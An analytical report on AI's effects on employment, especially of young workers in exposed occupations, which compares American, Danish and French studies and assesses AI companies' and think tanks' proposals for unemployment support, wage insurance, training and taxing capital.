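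Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also hired and lost staff, including young staff, at the same rates as other workplaces. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the employers who had adopted AI did not cause the fall.

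The survey helps explain why large gains in trials can fail to show up in pay and employment figures. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, only 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Among all chatbot users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some of the work was new, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

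French evidence from October 2026 is similar. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

### The newest American figures

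In October 2026 American employers added 165,000 jobs, and officials revised the gains for August and September upwards by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). But white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report counts 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs, the difference between the actual total and what it would have been if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. Growth might have slowed even without AI, since the report also names higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic as possible causes.

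Several studies have found that workers are having more trouble finding jobs than keeping them. In November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs faster than others.

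AI is unlikely to fully explain why unemployed people are finding jobs at a lower rate, because people in less exposed occupations are also struggling to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the overall fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to people in these occupations. They conclude that exposure to AI is an important but not dominant factor.

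Layoffs may be rising among a narrower group. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) track new unemployment benefit claims each month. They found no statewide surge from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but claims had risen among exposed workers with degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area. In September the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4 per cent with exposure defined by what AI could do, and by 9.1 per cent with exposure defined by how people use it.

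The evidence on new graduates conflicts. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each degree subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take. The US Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that, among graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

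Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among all recent graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The results held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Both studies could be right, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less, and a problem confined to a few subjects can disappear in an average of all graduates.

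Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the shares of workers across the economy in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Yale's update of 14 October 2026 still showed no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Why the studies disagree

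| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower in exposed occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Kaymak, United States | More and less exposed occupations | Larger rise in unemployment where exposure is high |
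| Orr and colleagues, United States | New graduates in more and less exposed subjects | Lower employment and earnings for the most exposed |
| Fairlie and Wu, United States | Recent graduates and other groups | No significant relative rise in unemployment |
| Hyman and colleagues, California | Benefit claims from more and less exposed occupations | No statewide surge, but more claims from exposed graduates |

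The American payroll study and the Danish study could produce these results even in the same country. Suppose two accountancy firms each hire ten trainees a year, and then one adopts AI. Both cut hiring to eight, while builders hire as many as before. A researcher comparing accountants with builders would find a 20 per cent fall in hiring, while one comparing the two firms would find no difference.

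AI could still be the cause if the firm without it lost business to the one that used it, or delayed hiring to see what AI could do. But the same pattern would appear if clients of both firms had cut their spending. Researchers who compare occupations can mistake the effect of something else for an effect of AI, while those who compare firms can miss any effect that spreads beyond the firms using AI.

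The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before employers had agents that could complete long tasks. The ADP data run to June 2026 and show the American gap widening from 15 to 19 per cent over the final year. Null results from 2024 are good evidence about that year's chatbots but much weaker evidence about the tools employers use now.

Unemployment figures based on benefit claims can miss graduates who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim. National surveys include these graduates but cover relatively few people of any one age and occupation, so a moderate change within such a group can be hard to distinguish from chance.

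### Interest rates and other rival causes

Interest rates began rising sharply in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have caused firms to stop hiring. Remote work may have made it harder to train young staff, and the pandemic disrupted many students' education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similarly affected by each. They used firms with records going back to 2018 and measured the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

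| Factor taken into account | Employment gap at ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8% |
| Working from home | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1% |
| All three | 8.0%, possibly due to chance |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Higher rates hurt construction, which has little exposure to AI, so on their own they might be expected to narrow the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect employment in general but poorly explain the fall in entry-level hiring. The test's measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could underestimate how much higher rates hurt employers of programmers and analysts.

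Adjusting for education halves the gap, more than any other adjustment does, but this result is hard to interpret. If degrees mostly teach the kind of knowledge that AI can reproduce, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and the larger figure is better, whereas the smaller figure is better if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies.

Remote work remains a possible explanation for the apparent effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of this effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this finding with payroll data, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

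The pandemic may also have created a temporary boom in exposed occupations. Their employment of young people, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and was roughly back where it started by November 2022. It then fell by about another 17 points, which the end of a boom would not explain. Removing technology firms from the data hardly changes the results.

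AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the fall in entry-level hiring, but none of these studies can establish how large a part. According to a Brookings review, claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That seems reasonable about how much to blame AI, but too cautious about whether young workers have a problem, since several independent sources now show that they do.

### From productivity to growth and wages

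Forecasts differ far more than these studies do. Humlum and Vestergaard note that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual growth in total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 0.07 percentage points over a decade. The period Amodei's forecast covers has not ended, but Fairlie and Wu report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expected more displacement by now.

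Acemoglu's calculation, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), multiplies a few numbers:

- About 20 per cent of the economy's work is exposed to AI.
- Employers will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all work.
- AI will cut labour costs in those tasks by 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 per cent.
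- The gain is 4.6 per cent of 14.4 per cent, or about 0.66 per cent over ten years.

The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues. The 27 per cent is the average of the savings in Noy and Zhang's writing trial and an early version of the call-centre study. The 23 per cent is the weakest number, because it comes from research on image-recognition systems, which cost a lot to adapt to each workplace. A language model needs much less adaptation.

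If employers automated 40 per cent of all work and AI removed the entire labour cost of that work, the same calculation would give a gain of about 21 per cent over the decade, or roughly 2 per cent a year. But this kind of calculation is reliable only for small changes, and it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, which could raise growth for a long time.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages if AI eventually became able to do every task that people can. Full automation arrives after about 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another. In the model, automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It pushes displaced workers into the remaining tasks, where they compete with one another and drive wages down. But investment in more machines raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable because the machines'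 work is of little use without them. For example, an accountant who can sign off a hundred sets of machine-prepared accounts in a day is worth more than one who can prepare and sign off two.

Wages can rise for years if investment keeps up with automation. They fall if automation gets too far ahead of investment, and collapse once machines can do everything. If a machine can do an hour of any accountant's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay an accountant much more than $2 an hour. Output can still grow rapidly, but nearly all the income goes to the owners of the machines, so some economists who take this scenario seriously focus on taxes and ownership. Korinek and Suh also describe a case in which there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, and wages keep rising.

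Most of the difference between Acemoglu's results and those of Korinek and Suh therefore comes from how much work they assume AI will take over. Acemoglu assumes about a twentieth in ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume all of it in five or twenty. The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is a good reason to think a twentieth is too low, at least for work people can do on a computer. It is much weaker evidence for full automation, which would also require machines to nurse patients and repair roofs. Steady wages in exposed occupations cannot rule out the more alarming scenarios, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages may keep rising until automation is well advanced.

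## Advice on cushioning job loss

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for supporting people who lose work because of AI. They want governments to track AI's effects on jobs more closely and to expand support as conditions worsen. Most of the measures, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and payments to people who take a lower-paid job, have been tried before, so there is evidence on how well they work. Many would do little for young people who cannot get a first job, even though the main signs of harm so far have appeared in that group.

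### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework* in June and addressed it mainly to the United States. The company starts with what governments would need at any level of unemployment: better data, people to interpret it, and working payment systems.

The data would come from better-funded statistical agencies, new surveys about AI, and reports from AI companies and employers on how they use AI and how their workforce changes. Anthropic, which would have to file such reports itself, asks for them here but left them out of its proposals on advanced AI. A small government unit would track AI's spread by sector, test whether institutions could absorb a shock, and flag early signs that policy should change. Payment systems matter because many states ran unemployment insurance on outdated software during the pandemic, took months to introduce emergency extensions,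 and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

Anthropic then sorts its measures into three tiers, mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with jobs changing faster than workers can adapt | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff, easier entry to licensed occupations, better job matching, capital accounts |
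| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, public investment in care and similar work, possible new taxes and ways to share wealth |

Anthropic would start the tier 1 measures now, because it thinks they make sense in almost any scenario, and would design the tier 2 measures in advance. It is less certain about tier 3, in which unemployment benefits would last much longer but gradually move towards the same amount for everyone. A programmer who earned $150,000 and a receptionist who earned $40,000 might receive different benefits at first, but Anthropic argues that this difference becomes hard to justify, on grounds of both fairness and cost, once unemployment lasts for years. The company is not yet ready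 to advocate specific taxes or methods of redistribution for this tier.

The right response also depends on whether the disruption is temporary or permanent. Anthropic advises withdrawing temporary support as the labour market recovers. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, it advises phasing out some of the lower-tier measures, because tying people's income to a job makes less sense when there are too few jobs.

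The framework grew out of Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which described nine ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy researchers, without necessarily endorsing them. The company grouped the ideas into three scenarios, as it later did with the tiers, but gave no figures for telling the scenarios apart. By June it had attached unemployment rates to the scenarios and was recommending most of the lower-tier measures itself. It had also added wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits, dropped a proposal to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and moved taxes on AI use from the moderate scenario to the most severe one.

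### What OpenAI and Google propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) came out two months before Anthropic's framework. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and invites others to improve, challenge or choose among them. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. It also offered people working on these and related ideas research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

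OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises several proposals on job loss. Existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, would have to work properly on a large scale. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would start automatically when disruption from AI passed defined thresholds. Health insurance, pensions and training would follow workers from job to job. Workers would also get a formal say in how their employers use AI, and a share of the gains through better pay, better benefits or shorter hours.

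OpenAI and Anthropic both propose wage insurance, training and automatic expansion of support. OpenAI puts more emphasis on working conditions, while Anthropic is more specific about when each measure should start and what research has found about it. That detail makes Anthropic's plan easier to criticise and therefore more useful to a government drafting a law.

According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Google has endorsed eight bipartisan measures proposed by others. One would collect better data on AI's effects on the labour market, and another would use tax credits to encourage training in AI skills.

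### Longer unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time. In the United States, a programme dating from 1970 extends the payments when unemployment in a state is high. Anthropic notes that these extensions can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making the extensions automatic and uniform across the states.

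The evidence for extending unemployment benefits is fairly good. According to research Anthropic cites, longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Other research shows that spending drops sharply when benefits run out.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets of this kind have failed in the past and could idle millions of workers. That is a reasonable worry about generous benefits when there are plenty of vacancies, but it is less convincing when jobs are scarce, which is when Anthropic would extend the payments.

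A bigger doubt is whether experience from recessions applies to AI. Employers started hiring again after both downturns, so people needed help only until they found work. In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would extend benefits and provide retraining and wage insurance if AI causes short spells of unemployment. If AI causes lasting, large-scale joblessness, an income guarantee would become more important, with less emphasis on getting people back to work. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company's tiers follow similar reasoning.

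Extending unemployment benefits does not help people who are ineligible for them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that claimants must have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months, and must be actively looking for work. A graduate who has never had a job fails the earnings test. Freelancers generally do not qualify either, even though AI agents can now complete a large share of some kinds of freelance work.

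Third Way, a Washington think tank, proposes a national system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and automatic expansion when layoffs rise. Anthropic's proposed monthly payments would reach new entrants who can document a long search for work, but the company places the payments in tier 2, so an unemployed graduate would not yet receive them at 5 or 6 per cent unemployment.

### Wage insurance

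Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. For example, if a worker loses a $60,000 job and finds another at $42,000, the insurance pays half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000.

- The worker's pay falls by $18,000 a year.
- Half of that is $9,000 a year, or $18,000 over two years.
- The cap reduces the total to $10,000, an average of $5,000 a year.
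- The worker's average income is therefore $47,000 for two years, and $42,000 after that.

Without the cap, the worker would have $51,000 a year during those two years. The cap saves the government money, but the insurance then replaces 28 per cent of the lost pay instead of half. The cap would matter most to people leaving well-paid office jobs, whose pay can fall furthest.

Wage insurance starts when a person finds work, just as unemployment benefit stops. It therefore gives people a reason to accept a job sooner, which can save the government money. If a worker would otherwise receive $500 a week in unemployment benefit and will pay $200 a week in tax in the new job, the government gains $700 for each week the worker starts earlier. A $10,000 wage insurance payout pays for itself if the worker starts about 14 weeks earlier. If the worker would have taken the job at the same time anyway,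 the government gains nothing from the payout.

Anthropic cites an American study which found that wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. It also acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American study covered older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, so its findings may not apply to programmers or accountants in their thirties. If AI reduced pay in many occupations at once, more people would claim wage insurance and fewer would have a better job to work towards.

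The insurance could also encourage people to take a job below their abilities when they would have found a better one by searching longer. It pays nothing to people looking for their first job, because they have no earlier wage to compare with the new one.

Wage insurance has support well beyond the AI companies, despite the mixed evidence. Third Way wants a federal scheme, and Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and costs of a related kind of protection. Carnegie Endowment researchers recommend designing and piloting wage insurance and collecting better data to prepare for a wide range of possible futures. A pilot seems the right next step. If the government offered the insurance to some displaced workers but not to similar ones, it could learn within a few years whether office workers respond as the older workers in the American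 study did.

### Training and retention

Governments often respond to job loss by paying for retraining, but Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional programmes as mixed. Shorter courses linked to particular employers and industries have done better and have significantly raised participants' incomes. This is plausible because an employer that helps design a course is more likely to have vacancies for those who finish it.

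Anthropic's October list included a grant designed by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. Employers would receive about $10,000 a year for creating a formal trainee position with structured training. Ball and Cass would fund the grant by redirecting subsidies from higher education. A grant like this fits the current evidence best of all the tier 1 measures, because it directly encourages entry-level hiring.

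The grant would cost more per extra job than it appears to, because some employers would claim it for trainees they already planned to hire. If a company received $10,000 grants for ten trainees but would have hired six of them anyway, the government would pay $100,000 for four extra jobs, or $25,000 each. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the training of the other six.

AI companies are paying for some training. OpenAI has committed to certifying 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, with partners including Walmart. This target doesn't measure whether the training helps people get better jobs. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* describes a $500 million fund led by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, with backers including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The fund has only about $3 for each American worker, so it makes sense that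 Raimondo plans to spend it on experiments and pilots.

Training also depends on there being jobs to train for. Anthropic accepts that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining and job matching may not restore full employment. In the less severe tiers, it suggests directing people to occupations with worker shortages, such as healthcare and childcare, and paying higher benefits to displaced workers who move into them.

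A retention credit gives employers a reason not to dismiss people. A company that adopts AI would receive a tax credit for several years if it moved its existing staff into substantially different roles. Research cited by Anthropic suggests that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock, but can also keep unproductive companies going. A government cannot easily tell whom an employer would have dismissed without the credit. Anthropic also warns of fraud, citing an American pandemic relief programme.

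Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has suggested a simpler tax change. American businesses can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deductions for training, including a $5,250 limit on tax-free help with education. Sharfuddin would remove that limit and let employers deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately. Tax officials would not have to decide which jobs AI had threatened, but companies could also deduct training they would have provided anyway.

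### Portable benefits and a shorter week

Losing a job in the United States can also mean losing health insurance, because many people get it through their employer. Brookings argued for portable health benefits in 2025, noting that even displaced workers who find new insurance may have to leave their doctors. OpenAI would also separate pensions and training from employers. Portable benefits would help people who move between jobs or work for several clients, whether or not AI was the reason. They would not replace lost wages, and someone would still have to pay for the insurance while people were out of work.

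OpenAI's most distinctive proposal for people who still have jobs is a trial of a 32-hour or four-day week without a pay cut. Employers would "hold output and service levels constant" (as quoted by NDTV), then turn the time saved into a permanently shorter week, paid leave or both.

To fit 40 hours of work into a four-day week of 32, people have to produce 25 per cent more per hour. The AI assistant in the call-centre study described earlier raised output by 15 per cent, which would allow a week of about 35 hours. Most workers in the Danish survey reported saving less than the eight hours a week that a four-day week requires, so many workplaces could not yet adopt one through AI's gains alone.

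Even when AI saves enough time, the employer has a cheaper option. Suppose a bank's call centre has 100 workers on 40-hour weeks, and AI lets each handle 25 per cent more calls.

- The bank can keep all 100 workers on 32 hours and pay them the same as before.
- It can keep 80 workers on 40 hours and cut its wage bill by a fifth.

The centre answers the same number of calls either way. Some employers might choose the shorter week to keep good staff or satisfy a union, but most would need another reason, so OpenAI suggests incentives for trials.

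The Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024) records a hearing on a bill to reduce the standard working week from 40 hours to 32. Such a law would cover employers who would never volunteer for a trial, including those with no gains from AI to share. OpenAI's proposed trials would be a safer first step, but the employers who volunteered would probably be those best able to make a shorter week work.

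### Would the triggers start in time?

A trigger is a measured threshold at which a policy starts or expands. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because governments already measure it regularly and people understand it. But the rate can hide serious harm to a small group.

If young workers in exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of the labour force and a fifth of them lose their jobs, the national unemployment rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, from 5 per cent to 5.4 per cent. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is 680,000 people, but no higher tier would start. Even if all young workers in exposed jobs lost them, unemployment would reach only 7 per cent.

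The official rate could rise by even less. It counts only people looking for work, so those who return to university or give up looking are left out. If half of the 680,000 did either, the rate would be about 5.2 per cent.

A national trigger can also be slow when the harm is widespread. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, nearly two years after the Great Recession began and some months after it had officially ended. The boundary of tier 3 is even less clear, because Anthropic does not specify which peak the unemployment rate would have to exceed. Monthly unemployment peaked at 14.8 per cent in April 2020, but economists estimate that about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933.

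Anthropic partly anticipates this objection, acknowledging that people may keep their jobs while their pay, security or quality of work gets worse. It therefore advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income alongside the unemployment rate. These measures would capture some of what the unemployment rate misses, such as graduates who settle for lower-paid work. But Anthropic sets no thresholds for them, so it is unclear what would happen if wages fell while unemployment stayed at 5 per cent. Most are also national averages, so they can miss changes that affect small groups, as the unemployment rate does.

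The tracking unit could help by monitoring particular sectors. OpenAI's version also partly solves the problem, since its measures would include "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement" as well as the unemployment rate, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. In the example above, a trigger based on young workers in exposed jobs would register a loss of 20 per cent instead of a rise of 0.4 points. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* likewise favours targeted, adaptive policies because AI's effects will be uneven.

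Narrow triggers depend on figures for small groups, which are less reliable. The American payroll data and the national survey differ so much on young workers in exposed occupations that support set to start at a 10 per cent fall would have started under one source but not the other. Governments could reduce the risk by introducing cheap measures, such as trainee grants, at early signs of trouble and keeping expensive ones until the evidence is stronger.

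The weakness of the main trigger matters a great deal for direct income support to people entering the labour market, the group with the clearest signs of trouble. It matters less for tier 1, which Anthropic wants governments to introduce immediately. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by moving the income support into tier 1, or by giving it a separate trigger based on how long new entrants take to find work.

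### Proposals from outside the companies

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies by what they are meant to do, instead of by how high unemployment gets:

- Brakes slow automation to give people time to adapt.
- Steers influence the choices of employers and workers, for example by encouraging uses of AI that help staff or by attracting young people to nursing and skilled trades.
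- Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work, as unemployment insurance does.
- Shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter week or public ownership of some of AI's wealth.

Most of the measures for displaced workers in both companies' plans are buffers. Brookings accepts that buffers are necessary but criticises the quality of existing ones, especially training in the United States, which spends little on it compared with other rich countries and still gets a poor return. It adds that training alone does not create good jobs. Under the Brookings classification, a government could use several kinds of policy at once, without waiting for unemployment to reach a particular level, but it would have less guidance on which to use first.

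Independent proposals also differ from some of the companies' ideas on whether support should depend on why someone lost their job. Anthropic's October list included an "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, modelled on US aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. It would start at about $700 million a year and grow if displacement increased. If the 680,000 young workers in the earlier example all qualified, they would receive about $1,000 each.

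A programme only for people who lose their jobs to AI would need to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of AI. Economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet settle this for whole occupations, so an official with one employer's account of a redundancy is unlikely to settle it for one person. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the problem by recommending a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours repairing ordinary unemployment insurance over creating a new programme. This would cost more, because more people would qualify, but it is fairer to people who lose similar jobs for reasons nobody can establish.

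Improving the unemployment system is also a better bet, while AI's effects remain uncertain, than a large, permanent programme that makes sense only if AI displaces millions. A better system would be worth having even if AI displaced very few people. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job loss does not excuse failing to help workers today, but this argument is much weaker for the larger programme.

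Some outside proposals address workers' power as well as their income. Brookings reports that just under 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the least unionised. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, but only after a long strike, which few junior accountants could organise. OpenAI's proposal for a formal say in how employers use AI would give workers some influence, but how much would depend largely on whether they could refuse a change or only comment on it.

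In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run a redesigned system of unemployment benefits and retraining. The system would help people who lost work and bring unions into contact with workers they might otherwise never meet. Better-organised workers could then bargain over AI before their employers dismissed anyone. But the scheme would take years to build, and legislators who dislike unions would probably oppose it even if they supported better benefits.

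### Slowing displacement

Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if disruption reached tier 2 levels and exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It cites economic theory by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that a technology's introduction should be steered or spread out when the disruption is large and governments cannot adequately compensate the people who lose out. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

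Introducing AI more slowly can reduce dismissals. Suppose that AI eventually cuts the number of workers the bank's call centre needs from 100 to 40, and that 15 workers leave each year for other reasons. The bank would dismiss 60 people if it made the whole change at once, but none if it spread the change over four years and did not replace those who left.

The delay still hurts people outside the bank, because 60 jobs that would have opened up over those years never do. Rules against rapid layoffs would therefore protect existing staff but not school-leavers, and could hurt school-leavers if employers became reluctant to hire anyone they might later struggle to dismiss. To protect young people too, the rules would have to cover hiring, but forcing a company to fill posts it no longer needs would be expensive and hard to enforce.

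Some states have already introduced narrower limits on automation. According to Brookings, Illinois passed laws in 2025 that prohibit using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Politically diverse states have followed California in requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Other bills would make employers assess the effects of automation before changing people's jobs. Legislators have often justified such rules on grounds of consumer safety as much as employment. This makes the rules easier to defend when a mistake could hurt a patient, but the safety argument would seldom protect a call-centre worker or a junior programmer.

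A tax could slow automation more generally. In an article for The American Prospect, Congressman Greg Casar proposes taxing AI and using the money to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The government would adjust the rate to keep AI from raising unemployment, much as it adjusts a telephone charge every quarter to pay for subsidised service. Casar accepts that the tax might slow adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. But officials would need to know how many jobs AI had eliminated to set the rate accurately, and nobody currently has that information.

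Delay also postpones AI's benefits, such as cheaper services. If a country slows automation on its own, some of the work may move to competitors abroad. These drawbacks are easier to accept if workers use the time to retrain or retire, and if governments use it to repair their unemployment systems. If nobody uses the time, the same people lose their jobs a few years later.

Anthropic's plan to wait for tier 2 would avoid slowing a useful technology on weak evidence. But at 10 per cent unemployment, roughly 8 million more Americans would be out of work than at 5 per cent, and a rule that slows further layoffs would not give them their jobs back. Governments could at least write the rules and collect the necessary data before tier 2 begins, as Anthropic recommends for the other tier 2 measures.

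## Advice on sharing the gains

Supporting people who lose work costs money, and governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies and machines, a government could have more people to support and less revenue to do it with. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore published ideas for spreading the ownership of capital, taxing it more heavily, paying everyone an income, or giving everyone access to AI itself. In 2026 OpenAI also discussed giving the US government part of the company.

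### When income moves from wages to capital

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. The labour share can fall without making workers poorer. Suppose national income is $100 and workers receive $60 of it. If AI cuts their share to 50 per cent but raises national income to $120, they still receive $60. The whole $20 gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from $40 to $60.

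Most people would see little of that gain, because few own much capital. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth own 93 per cent of American equities.

Anthropic points out that the United States taxes labour at substantially higher effective rates than capital, so a shift in income from labour to capital reduces tax revenue as a share of the economy. If the rates were 30 per cent on labour income and 15 per cent on capital income, for example, each dollar that shifted would yield 15 cents in tax instead of 30.

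- With a labour share of 60 per cent, revenue is (60% × 30%) + (40% × 15%) = 24 per cent of national income.
- With a labour share of 50 per cent, it is (50% × 30%) + (50% × 15%) = 22.5 per cent.

The economy would have to grow by about 6.7 per cent for the government to collect as much as before. At 2 per cent a year, that would take a little over three years, and public salaries and pensions would normally rise in the meantime. Alternatively, the government could get back to 24 per cent by raising the tax rate on capital from 15 to 18 per cent.

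A ten-point fall in the labour share is therefore manageable for the budget. A collapse to 30 per cent would be harder to manage, because revenue would drop to 19.5 per cent of income and the tax rate on capital would have to rise to about 21 per cent, even if the government spent nothing extra on people without work.

The actual gap between the two rates may be wider than in this example. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated effective tax rates of more than 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. Such a gap also gives employers a reason to buy software even where a worker would do the job as cheaply.

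### What Anthropic recommends and what it only names

Anthropic wants governments to start expanding capital accounts now. These are investment accounts that the government opens for individuals. The company puts all its other measures for sharing the gains in its third tier, which is for unemployment above historical peaks, and offers them only as candidates for research. The candidates for raising revenue are a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use, and taxes on the digital sector. The candidates for sharing the money are a universal basic income, public wealth funds, part-ownership of AI companies by workers, and much larger capital accounts.

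Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was slightly bolder in an essay published alongside the framework in June 2026. He argues that economists have generally been right to treat growth as fragile, so taxing to reduce inequality can slow it. Powerful AI could change this by producing very rapid growth while replacing human thinking across the economy. The danger is that the economy would then get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income, and universal capital accounts are another option.

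The argument holds only if growth speeds up. If a government raised taxes on capital heavily and growth stayed at 2 per cent, the old trade-off would still apply. Amodei's and Anthropic's proposals are conditional for this reason. But Amodei also writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", which is only half right while governments tax capital lightly, because legislators would still have to vote to tax the larger base.

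### Capital accounts

Under a US law passed in 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays invested until the child turns 18. Anthropic would make these accounts permanent and extend them to young adults starting work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move house.

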